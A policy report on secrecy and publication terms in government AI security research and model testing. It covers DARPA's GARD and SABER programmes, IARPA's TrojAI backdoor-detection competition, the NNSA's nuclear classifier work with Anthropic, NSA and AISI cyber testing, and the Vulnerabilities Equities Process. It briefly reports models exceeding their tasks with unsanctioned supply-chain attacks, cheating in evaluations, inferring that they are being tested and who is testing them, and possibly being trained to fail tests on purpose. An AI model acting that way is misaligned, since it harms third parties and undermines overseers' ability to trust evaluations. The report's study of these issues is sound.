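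Appeals show that agencies often keep secrets for too long. In fiscal 2024, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which represents the main national security departments and the National Archives, decided appeals over 33 documents. It released 20 in full and six in part, and kept seven entirely secret. These figures don't measure how often agencies are wrong to classify a new finding, because people tend to appeal when they expect to win and some of the documents were decades old, including papers on American involvement in Laos in 1961.

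A centre could measure this itself by giving a random sample of its classified findings each year to a cleared reviewer from outside the agency, who would decide whether each one met the four conditions. The centre could then publish the percentage that failed without revealing any of the findings.

### Who can challenge a marking

Authorised holders of classified information, such as cleared employees and contractors, can challenge its classification. Under the order, agencies should encourage and expect these challenges, and must protect challengers from retribution and give them an impartial review. Challengers who lose can appeal to the interagency panel.

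Challenges to classification decisions seldom reach the appeals panel. In fiscal 2024 the panel received one, from someone at the NSA. It upheld the agency's decision to classify but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were secret. Other people may have objected too, since agencies may settle challenges internally. Still, analysts have little to gain by challenging colleagues who will decide on their next promotion.

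An outside researcher without access to the information cannot use this procedure, but can ask an agency to review a document for declassification. The researcher can take the request to the panel if the agency refuses it and rejects an internal appeal, or if the agency takes more than a year over the original request or 180 days over the appeal. A successful request can affect other documents, because the Information Security Oversight Office requires agencies to update their guides to reflect the panel's decisions.

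Appeals to the panel take too long to help someone who wants to know about a flaw in a current AI model. About 1,200 were pending in fiscal 2024, when the panel decided 14 and closed another 44 without a decision. At that rate, it would need about 20 years to clear the backlog, even with no new appeals. The panel can send a case back to an agency that has failed to respond, but the agency may then have another year to answer.

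The other route is a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains that an agency can withhold a document on national security grounds only if it is "in fact properly classified". A judge can therefore review whether the document was properly classified, although judges usually defer to agencies on what would damage national security.

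Signing a nondisclosure agreement to gain access can leave researchers less able to contest decisions about their own writing. If the agreement requires them to submit a paper for pre-publication review, they cannot use the order's challenge procedure for that paper and must rely on whatever appeal the review process provides.

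## Giving outside researchers access and setting their publication terms

Before outside researchers study an unreleased AI model, they need to know what they will be free to publish. Under Section 704 of S. 4615, the 2026 bill from the Senate Intelligence Committee, the NSA's director would write the terms for using the proposed test-bed. Those terms could limit what researchers publish "only to the extent necessary" to protect classified information, or proprietary information about models that companies had agreed to supply.

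This is a good starting rule because it makes publication the default and allows only two exceptions. Neither controlled unclassified information (CUI) nor embarrassment to the agency is one of them. But the rule leaves most of the practical decisions to the director.

### Gaps in the test-bed rule

The bill does not name anyone to judge whether a restriction is necessary, so the director or the centre's staff would presumably decide. Suppose a university team finds a prompt that makes an unreleased model ignore its safeguards in 40 of 100 attempts. A reviewer who read "necessary" narrowly might remove only the prompt from the team's paper. A stricter reviewer might also remove the model's name, the success rate and any other details that would let a reader repeat the experiment. The bill gives the team no basis for insisting on the narrow reading.

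The NSA might also find it easier to classify a result from its test-bed than one from a university laboratory, because it can more plausibly argue that the government controls results produced on the agency's computers under the agency's terms. The director could settle this by stating in the terms that researchers own their results and that using the test-bed does not give the government control of them.

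Classified and open material can mix even when everyone is careful. If a cleared member of the team reads a Secret report on how a foreign service attacks similar models and then suggests a test, the results may have to be classified Secret too. Uncleared members might then be unable to read the results of their own experiment. A team could reduce this risk by finishing and writing up its open experiments before any cleared member looks at the intelligence.

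The committee wrote more helpful rules for its intelligence-sharing pilot in section 701 of the same bill. That section requires the director to set procedures for removing sensitive details from intelligence or lowering its classification. The procedures may include "tear lines", which divide a document so that more people can read the part below the line. Section 704 has no equivalent, but Congress could extend these procedures to the test-bed.

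The company that supplies a model could have more influence than the publication rule suggests. The bill does not define "proprietary information", so a company could claim that it includes weaknesses found in testing, as it might under the House bill for the NIST centre. Congress could close that gap in the same way, by protecting only what the company hands over. Even then, the company could refuse to supply the model unless researchers signed a separate agreement letting it veto their papers. Section 704 does not rule this out. The company should get a fixed period to repair a flaw before publication.

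Section 704 sets no deadline for reviewing a paper and provides no appeal. A researcher could perhaps sue, but the case would probably take longer than the review. Delay would be particularly harmful because the test-bed is meant for models that companies have not yet released. After six months of review, a paper may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

A shortage of computing could restrict access as much as any publication rule. The bill still relies on resources from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which has been revoked. Other federal agencies would pay for their own use, but researchers would get a subsidy that needs funding. If AI companies lent the computers as well as the models, researchers would depend on those companies even more.

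### Programmes designed for publication

American agencies have tried several ways of working with outside researchers on AI security. One of the most open was the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme, which the Pentagon's DARPA announced in February 2019. It funded defences against inputs that make an AI system err, such as stickers that cause a camera to misread a road sign.

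In its 2019 solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA told applicants that it did not expect to restrict the publication of fundamental research. It listed publications among the deliverables for the planned four years. Foreign organisations and individuals could take part if they complied with export controls and any applicable security rules.

DARPA could offer these terms because it had left the most sensitive work out of the GARD programme. Teams could use only published attacks and could not develop new ones. Attacks on military and other government systems were also out of scope. If a proposal went beyond fundamental research, officials would either help the applicant change it or require them to accept restrictions. Most arguments about secrecy could therefore take place before anyone signed a contract. But relying on published attacks meant that GARD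 could not prepare defences against a new attack until somebody else had published it.

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) described the tools that its GARD programme was offering to the public. Researchers could use Armory, a virtual test-bed, to try their defences against known attacks under repeatable conditions. Armory relied on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predated GARD and that the programme was improving. ExecutiveGov reported that GARD also used a public collection of images showing physical "patch" attacks. The programme's manager told MeriTalk that cryptographers had improved their technology by "letting people take a run at things".

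GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and DARPA passed some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. A DARPA official told DefenseScoop (2024) that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses". That is the sponsor's own assessment, but outsiders can test it by using Armory to run newer attacks against defences whose code is available.

The NSA has funded open university research for longer, through its Science of Security initiative. It began supporting university groups known as "lablets" in 2012, according to SoS VO's *NSA SoS Research Initiative*. The agency had invited almost 300 university departments to compete for funding, as it explained in *National Security Agency Announces the Creation of New "Lablets"* (2014). A new group of lablets started twenty projects in 2018, on subjects including privacy and the measurement of security, and the NSA let their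 researchers work with other institutions.

In autumn 2023 the NSA replaced the lablets with "virtual institutes", which each group related projects from a few universities. The NSA said in 2024 that this would let it add and retire projects as knowledge advanced, and that it would share the results widely through an unclassified online repository.

The NSA seems to have controlled this research mainly by choosing the projects. One summary, CPS-VO's *Lablet Activities*, covers seven "NSA-approved" projects on sharing information securely and reports that several had led to publications or conference talks. A sponsor has little reason to censor papers if it never gave the researchers secrets. But these researchers probably learned little about the attacks NSA analysts were seeing. The publications and talks listed in the summary also do not show whether the research made anyone's systems safer.

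### Public papers and hidden tests

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, kept its tests secret while publishing most of the material that researchers needed. In 2020 its TrojAI programme began researching ways to detect backdoors, or "trojans", in trained AI models, and in 2022 IARPA added research on removing them.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme's evaluators built 19,264 models, roughly half of which contained trojans. For each round of the competition, the evaluators published one set of models for researchers to develop detectors with and withheld another for testing. NIST ran the tests and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

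To enter, a team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and uploaded it. NIST ran it on hidden test models in a virtual machine with no network connection, then returned the results. NIST did not check the submitted code, but each team had to name a contact at its institution. The evaluators withheld the test models because a team that had them could have solved part of the problem by hand, and the aim was to produce an automatic detector.

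An AI security centre could use the same method with a model too sensitive to lend out. Researchers would send their tool to the centre and get back only the scores. This suits tests designed in advance but works less well for finding new kinds of attack, because researchers often need to see a model's odd answers to decide what to try next.

IARPA's website links to TrojAI's data, documentation, leaderboard and final report. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) added models that the evaluators had left out of earlier rounds, with a warning that some might be poorly trained. In *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, Peraton, a contractor on the programme, counted more than 150 academic publications and noted that the Alan Turing Institute had used the data to develop defences. Peraton has an interest in presenting the programme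 as a success, but the institute's work suggests that the data was useful to researchers outside it.

NIST warned that the scores applied only to the specific dataset in each test, and later experiments showed why. Four detectors had perfectly separated clean language models from compromised ones. When evaluators tried them on models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. This second test used only 12 models, and detectors in an earlier experiment on question-answering models lost little accuracy. Even so, the teams would have had trouble finding the weakness themselves, because they had developed their detectors on models with reliable backdoors.

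Reese and colleagues also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. This is a practical reason to admit more than one outside group to a test-bed.

Yet even with public data and a public leaderboard, Reese and colleagues engaged the research community less than they had hoped. This may be partly because researchers had to turn experimental code into a program that would run unattended on someone else's machine. A test-bed for leading commercial models would also need far more computing power than TrojAI used. TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters, and its test server had six graphics processors, later replaced by four newer ones.

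### Attacking military systems

DARPA took almost the opposite approach in a 2025 programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA argued that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they had complete control over the data, so the results might not hold in a real military operation.

DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with two exercises. In one, attackers would try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle by interfering with its AI. In the other, they would try to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance. The attackers could use printed patterns, hacking or electronic interference, and would receive no passwords or model weights beforehand.

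SABER includes the military targets and new attacks that GARD excluded, and its publication terms are much stricter. DARPA does not treat the programme as fundamental research, and researchers need the agency's approval before they submit a paper. Asked whether university subcontractors could do fundamental research without publication restrictions, DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that any potential publication would need review and approval. Under GARD, by contrast, a subcontractor could do fundamental research within a restricted project if the main contractor justified it.

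Researchers may have trouble finding out what is secret. The programme's classification guide is itself CUI, and DARPA sent it only to eligible organisations that requested it by a deadline. A main contractor could share the guide with a university only after checking that the university's computers met the CUI rules. A student might therefore have to decide whether to join before reading the rules governing their work.

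DARPA planned to start SABER in early November 2025. On that schedule the second exercise would run until about August 2027, so it is too early to judge the programme's results. Strict control over publication seems justified for the exercises, since a paper on how to stop a particular military vehicle could help an enemy immediately. It is harder to justify for all the work between exercises. DARPA expected that teams could do "a good amount" of their research in unclassified settings, but its approval rule covers that research too.

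### Choosing a publication clause

A research contract can give the sponsor anything from no say over a paper to complete control:

| Clause | What the sponsor can do | Main cost to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Read the paper when everyone else does | Probably no access to secrets or unreleased models |
| Review for comment | Suggest changes, but not insist on them | A short delay, and some pressure to please the funder |
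| Review with a veto | Block all or part of the paper | Possible loss of the whole paper |
| Time limit | Delay the paper until a fixed date | A rival may publish first |
| Open paper and restricted annex | Keep agreed details from the public | Extra writing, and results that others cannot fully check |

For most test-bed research, sponsors would do best to combine a review for comment within 30 days with a veto over only classified information and material that a company had supplied. The reviewer would have to mark each disputed passage, and the researcher could appeal to an official outside the centre.

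The contract also needs to say what happens if the centre misses the deadline. Otherwise, a researcher who publishes on day 31 is taking a legal risk, and a cautious university will tell them to wait. For unclassified work, the contract can treat silence as consent. This would not be safe for a paper that might contain classified information, because a missed deadline does not declassify anything. The contract could instead require that such a paper go automatically to the outside official once it is overdue, so that the centre could not block publication by failing to respond.

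A restricted annex is most useful when the sensitive part of a paper is a detail, such as the exact wording of an attack or the name of a target. It is much less useful if it contains all the evidence for the paper's main claim, because a journal's reviewers would have to take that claim on trust. A body such as NIST could help by repeating the experiment with the restricted material and publishing the result, much as NIST did with TrojAI's hidden models.

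The contract should cover research that becomes sensitive after it starts. In DARPA's GARD programme, the Pentagon's rules for safeguarding information did not apply to fundamental research, but the agency warned that they would apply to any work that stopped being fundamental during the award. For example, a student might spend two years studying published attacks and then discover a serious new one. A fair contract would let the student publish everything finished before the change, and leave the project and take that work with them if the new terms were unacceptable.

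### Students and foreign nationals

A veto harms a doctoral student more than a professor. A professor with several projects can probably survive the loss of one paper, but a student may have only two or three to put in a thesis, which examiners must be able to read. Delay can do nearly as much harm. If a student sends a paper for review on 1 March and the review takes 60 days, the student will miss a 15 April conference deadline even if the reviewer approves the paper unchanged, and may have to look for a job without it.

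Supervisors can protect students by giving them only the open part of a project. The restricted part then takes longer and costs more, because staff with other career options have to do it, but those staff are better placed to accept the risk.

A sponsor's veto over publication can create a problem for foreign students even if the sponsor never uses it, because the university may lose its exemption from export controls by accepting it.

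SABER's rules were stricter still. DARPA allowed foreign professors and students to work for a subcontractor only if they were "U.S. persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents but not people on ordinary student visas. Permanent residents could not work on anything classified or marked CUI, and the main contractor needed a plan to keep them away from classified work. The lead researcher was supposed to be an American citizen with a clearance. Even citizens without a clearance would find it difficult to take part fully, because everyone at the exercises needed one at Secret level or above.

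These divisions are awkward in a university laboratory, where people share code and discuss one another's results. If half a research group cannot see the CUI, the professor has to hold separate meetings and keep track of what each student may hear. Some groups will turn down the funding for this reason.

Section 704 would let the NSA decide whether to admit foreign researchers to the test-bed, because it offers access to "private sector and academic researchers" without mentioning citizenship. Participants in the section 701 pilot, by contrast, must be US citizens. The 2024 draft, which AGORA reproduces, also did not mention citizenship and referred to "qualified independent third-party researchers". If Congress wants the test-bed to draw on the whole American research community, it should state that uncleared foreign students may use it for unclassified work, subject to export law.

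### Signs that the terms are failing

Slow reviews are the easiest problem to measure, but a centre can choose figures that make its reviews look faster than they are. If nine papers take 20 days each and one takes 400, the median is 20 days, although one researcher has waited more than a year. The centre should publish the longest wait as well as the median. It should also count the time from submission to final decision, so that a reviewer cannot restart the count by asking for changes.

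Abandoned papers are harder to count, because researchers who expect a refusal may never submit anything. A centre could compare the projects it approved with the papers published within three years, then have someone outside the agency ask what happened to the projects that produced none. Some projects will have failed, but if several researchers say they gave up because of the review, the centre needs to change its terms.

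Some universities will not sign a contract that lets a sponsor block publication or exclude foreign students, and their researchers may not bother to apply. A survey of participants would miss these universities, so the centre should also ask universities why they withdrew or never applied. The publication rules may not always be the reason, since TrojAI attracted less outside interest than its organisers wanted even though its data were public.

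The centre should also record whether companies keep supplying models to researchers who publish unwelcome results. If a company stops after one critical paper, other researchers will notice and may avoid testing for the weaknesses the company least wants published.

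## Testing commercial models with classified knowledge

Government staff also test companies' models themselves, partly in secret. The questions may be classified, because a good question about a weapon shows where someone trying to build one is likely to get stuck. The reason for asking may be classified too. A tester who keeps trying one obscure way into a power company's network may reveal that a foreign service has used it. The answers can be the most sensitive part. When a model explains a step in making a nuclear weapon, only someone who knows the secret can say whether the explanation is right, and marking it correct confirms the secret to everyone who reads the result.

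An AI company cannot run such a test alone, because its staff do not know the right answers. It has to give the government access to its model and then rely on officials to explain what they found.

### A filter for nuclear questions

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's model Claude. Its staff looked for ways people could use the model to help develop a weapon. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed nobody had used a leading model in a top secret environment before.

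After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, which the company calls crucial. The staff then used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts worrying conversations from harmless ones.

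The NNSA and Anthropic still had to find out whether the classifier worked. The NNSA had to keep some information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more like them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. The two sides then made changes and repeated the process.

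In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so the harmless ones were a small sample of perhaps 80 or 90. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50 would still have about a one-in-five chance of labelling 80 of them without a mistake. In 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms.

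The classifier had more trouble with real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous-looking prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reports that the classifier performs well on real traffic but gives no accuracy figure for this.

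Anthropic ran the classifier alongside Claude, on a percentage of its traffic, without having to change the model itself. It planned to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The public got a description of the method and the accuracy figures, but not the list or the secrets behind it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the list misses a dangerous route to a weapon, but they can see from the figures where the evidence is thin, which they cannot do for the US testing programme of 2026.

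### The American testing programme

Civilian scientists at NIST had already been testing commercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with NIST's centre in August 2024, and other large developers joined them in 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. It published some of this work, including evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it released jointly with AISI in late 2024.

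In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to lead the testing of models' hacking abilities. The White House gave them 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning a secret set of standard tests. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

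A company can ask the government to assess a model that is still in development. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. This window is short, so if testers report a serious weakness on day 25, the company must fix it in five days, postpone the release or give its partners a model it knows is flawed.

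Companies can choose whether to hand over a model, but Breaking Defense (2026), a defence news site, notes that they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the agency decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The NSA can hardly run a benchmark on a model it cannot access, so a company could probably avoid assessment until it put the model on sale, after which it could not refuse.

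Officials will share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company might therefore learn that its model is covered, and so dangerous, without learning which tests led to the decision or which safeguards to improve. Officials may have good reason to withhold details, since a full explanation could expose a weakness in a real control system. A list like the NNSA's would help by showing the company's engineers what to block without revealing everything the testers knew, but the order does not require one.

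The order also does not require a company to change its model or the government to publish any results. Under its terms, nothing in the testing section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted that it creates substantial institutions, including the NSA's benchmarks and the review before release.

### The withheld framework

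The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the terms of the programme. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it. Rogue AI agents had broken into companies only weeks before, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, which gave officials reason to hurry.

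Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under disclosure law on 7 August and soon sued. Its complaint called the programme a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. In September the government handed over 132 pages. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the framework had been revealed only "very partly".

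Protect Democracy then narrowed its request but still sought the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. They included a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

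The government withheld the framework under three exemptions, which broadly cover classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal papers. It also said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. That is plausible for a list of test questions but harder to accept for all seven pages of a framework that companies are meant to join, because they presumably have to know how long the government will keep their model and who will see it. If officials have shown companies the text, the government will also find it harder to argue that the framework is an internal paper.

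The civilian centre may have become more secretive too. In a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House about a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test findings. Budd supported the NSA's role in testing but wanted the centre's research published where possible. Publication lets the centre warn businesses about security weaknesses, as it did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

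Any ban was apparently incomplete. That summer, AISI published a joint assessment with the American centre, finding that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than leading US closed models. Officials may have been more willing to publish results about a foreign competitor than about an unreleased American model.

### The NSA as tester and customer

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models". DiMolfetta, who reported the remark, pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or getting access to it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name any companies or say whether one had supplied an unreleased model. His remark is not evidence that the testing programme was fully running.

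The NSA also wants these models for its own work. The New York Times, citing unnamed current and former officials, reported that the agency was trying out Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The officials said the NSA was using it to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

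If that is right, the agency that judges whether a model is dangerously good at hacking also benefits from having such a model. Its expertise makes it a strong tester, but it might prefer to keep a particular ability from the public while its own staff keep using it. The order requires the director to consult civilian officials but not to get their agreement. Requiring at least one of them to agree before the director designates a model would be a modest safeguard.

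According to DiMolfetta, the White House told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, which leaves a large gap. The NSA can test these models without the developer's permission, but only after the developer has published them. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, delaying a closed American model gives defenders some months at most before a similar open model is free to download.

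### Reports of rejected models

VandeHei's Axios article of 6 December went much further than the official account. It said that the NSA "occasionally slows" unreleased models and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". It did not name the models, companies or officials involved, and it did not attribute the claim to any source, even an anonymous one. VandeHei had spent the week in Washington and San Francisco and may well have heard it from people who knew, but readers have no way to check.

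VandeHei found the secrecy hard to explain but praised the government's approach as "smart, proactive thinking". The article also described a request that AI companies pause some encryption research, and the NSA publicly pushed back on that account two days later (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

"Rejected" could mean that officials forbade a release, advised against it or asked for more safeguards first. A ban would go well beyond the June order, which presents the programme as voluntary. But the order leaves the government's other legal powers intact, and officials have used some of them. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to relax limits on military use of its models, though a judge temporarily blocked parts of that action. An export control dispute over Mythos 5 also cut off parts of the NSA from the model for a time. Companies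 might therefore treat a government request as an instruction.

Companies also hold models back on their own. Anthropic kept the first version of Mythos from the public because it feared people would misuse the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. An unreleased model is therefore weak evidence of a government veto. The claim of a veto is plausible, since the NSA had the motive and the contacts, but it needs at least one named model or one official willing to confirm it.

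### Britain's public tests

AISI also tests models with their safeguards switched off and consults the NCSC, an intelligence agency's defensive arm, but it publishes much more. The best recent example is its work on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI then built harder simulations in consultation with the NCSC.

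Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. A model that succeeds must therefore find a route they did not intend. The full paper, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports tests of three OpenAI models:

| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
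| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, without human help.

The same account lists the test's limits. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Because the safeguards were off, the result is a better guide to what a thief with a copy of the weights might do than to what a criminal could do with the public version. The test also didn't include other companies' models, although AISI expects to test some later.

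AISI's web page for the paper credits a team rather than individual authors. AISI states that it consulted the NCSC, without saying what the NCSC contributed. The NCSC may have offered general advice on how companies protect their networks, or knowledge from real attacks. If classified intelligence entered the test, it most likely did so through this consultation, so the secrecy may be reasonable.

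*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said organisations must now reassess their resilience. Because the test results were published, a company's security manager could immediately take them to the board along with that advice.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published an unflattering result from a test it ran before a model's release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated scenarios, including on the software supply chain, when testers had asked it only to complete a cyber evaluation. It did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI released the finding with a technical report in September. It was still able to test OpenAI's models without their safeguards for its December report, so publishing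 the finding evidently did not end the company's cooperation.

### Can anyone check a secret test?

Critics of secret testing say it lets officials regulate companies without anyone being able to correct the officials' mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

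Mistakes are likely, because testing these models is difficult even for experienced staff. AISI has found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. It has also found that models score differently when testers give them more computing power, so the NSA could put the same model above or below its threshold by changing how much it allows. If the NSA's benchmark had a setup error like the one in Zero Energy, a company might never learn of it. The June order also gives companies no right to challenge their results in court.

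One argument for secrecy is that attackers could use a benchmark built around real weaknesses in real networks as a manual. Another is that a developer that wanted to avoid the "covered" label could train its model to fail the published tasks while leaving its general hacking ability intact. This could also happen by accident if the training data included the tasks and a safe way of refusing them.

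These are strong reasons to hide the test questions, but a capable model might still work out that the NSA was testing it and behave differently, even if its developer had never seen the questions. When AISI put an open-source AI agent in an isolated test environment, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

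The danger of misuse and gaming does not justify hiding everything else. AISI published how often the models broke into its network, how quickly the fastest run finished and which conditions made the task easier, and a criminal could do little with that information. IARPA likewise posted the scores from its TrojAI competition while keeping the test models hidden. There is even less reason to hide the rules on which models the NSA tests, who makes the decision and how a company can object.

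The threshold for a covered model is harder to publish, because an exact score would give companies a target to stay just below. The NSA could instead describe the level in general terms, such as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Companies could then plan for a review, and Congress could judge whether the threshold was sensible.

Cleared scientists from NIST could rerun a sample of the secret tests and publish how often their decisions matched the NSA's. A company that disagreed with a designation could send its own cleared engineers to examine the results and appeal to an official outside the agency. Twice a year, the government could also publish how many models it had tested, how many it had designated and how many releases it had asked companies to delay or cancel. These totals would help establish whether the rejections VandeHei described took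 place, without revealing any test questions.

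## Disclosing a vulnerability or keeping it

An American agency that finds an unknown flaw in a commercial product is not supposed to decide alone whether to keep it secret. Since 2010 the government has had a Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which departments that want a flaw fixed can argue with those that want to use it. The public knew little about its rules until November 2017, when the Trump administration published a charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). According to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017), the administration was answering calls for openness that grew after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools.

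The charter favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest in the use of the vulnerability". The rest deals with who must demonstrate that interest and to whom.

### From discovery to decision

Agencies and their contractors must submit a flaw if it is both newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw is publicly known if the vendor is aware of it or anyone has published it. The procedure then runs as follows:

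1. The agency reports the flaw to a secretariat, names the affected products and recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting knowledge of it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with a stake in the matter has five business days to agree or object.
4. If one objects, specialists from both sides have seven business days to settle the dispute.
5. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if it cannot reach consensus.
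6. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council's staff and committees.

After a decision to disclose a flaw, the agency should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. If the flaw is kept secret, the board must reconsider it every year.

The board meets monthly. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, along with the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Commerce and the Treasury can speak for companies and banks that use the affected product. The NSA, which has a strong interest in the outcome, is represented through the Defense Department and also runs the secretariat, which keeps the records.

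The charter's criteria cover defence, intelligence and law enforcement, relations with industry, and relations with other countries. On defence, officials must ask how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether enough users would install a patch to outweigh the harm of informing attackers. Officials can also choose something between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or warning allied governments in secret.

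### What escapes the process

The charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with partners or involved in sensitive operations. A classified annex defines these categories, so outsiders cannot tell how much they cover. If a foreign service shares a flaw on condition that the Americans keep it secret, the board may never vote on it. Agencies must still report exempted flaws to the board's chair and tell the members how many there are.

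Under the charter, some weaknesses do not count as vulnerabilities, including bad configurations, the misuse of a product's ordinary features, and the discovery that a product has no security by design. Flaws that security researchers or incident responders intend to disclose quickly also bypass the board, which is sensible because nobody is proposing to keep them.

Congress later required annual reports. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the intelligence committees must receive a classified count of the flaws submitted, excluded and disclosed. The public is entitled to know how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those the vendors patched. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for fiscal 2023 but gives the number patched as unknown. Of those disclosures, 29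 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the government had kept in earlier years and then reconsidered.

The ten reconsidered flaws are mildly encouraging because they show that the yearly review sometimes changes a decision. But without knowing how many flaws the government kept, readers can't tell whether the 39 it disclosed were nearly all it found or a small fraction.

In 2015 the NSA said, without giving a total, that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Vendors had fixed some of the other 9% before the NSA notified them, and the agency had withheld the rest for national security reasons.

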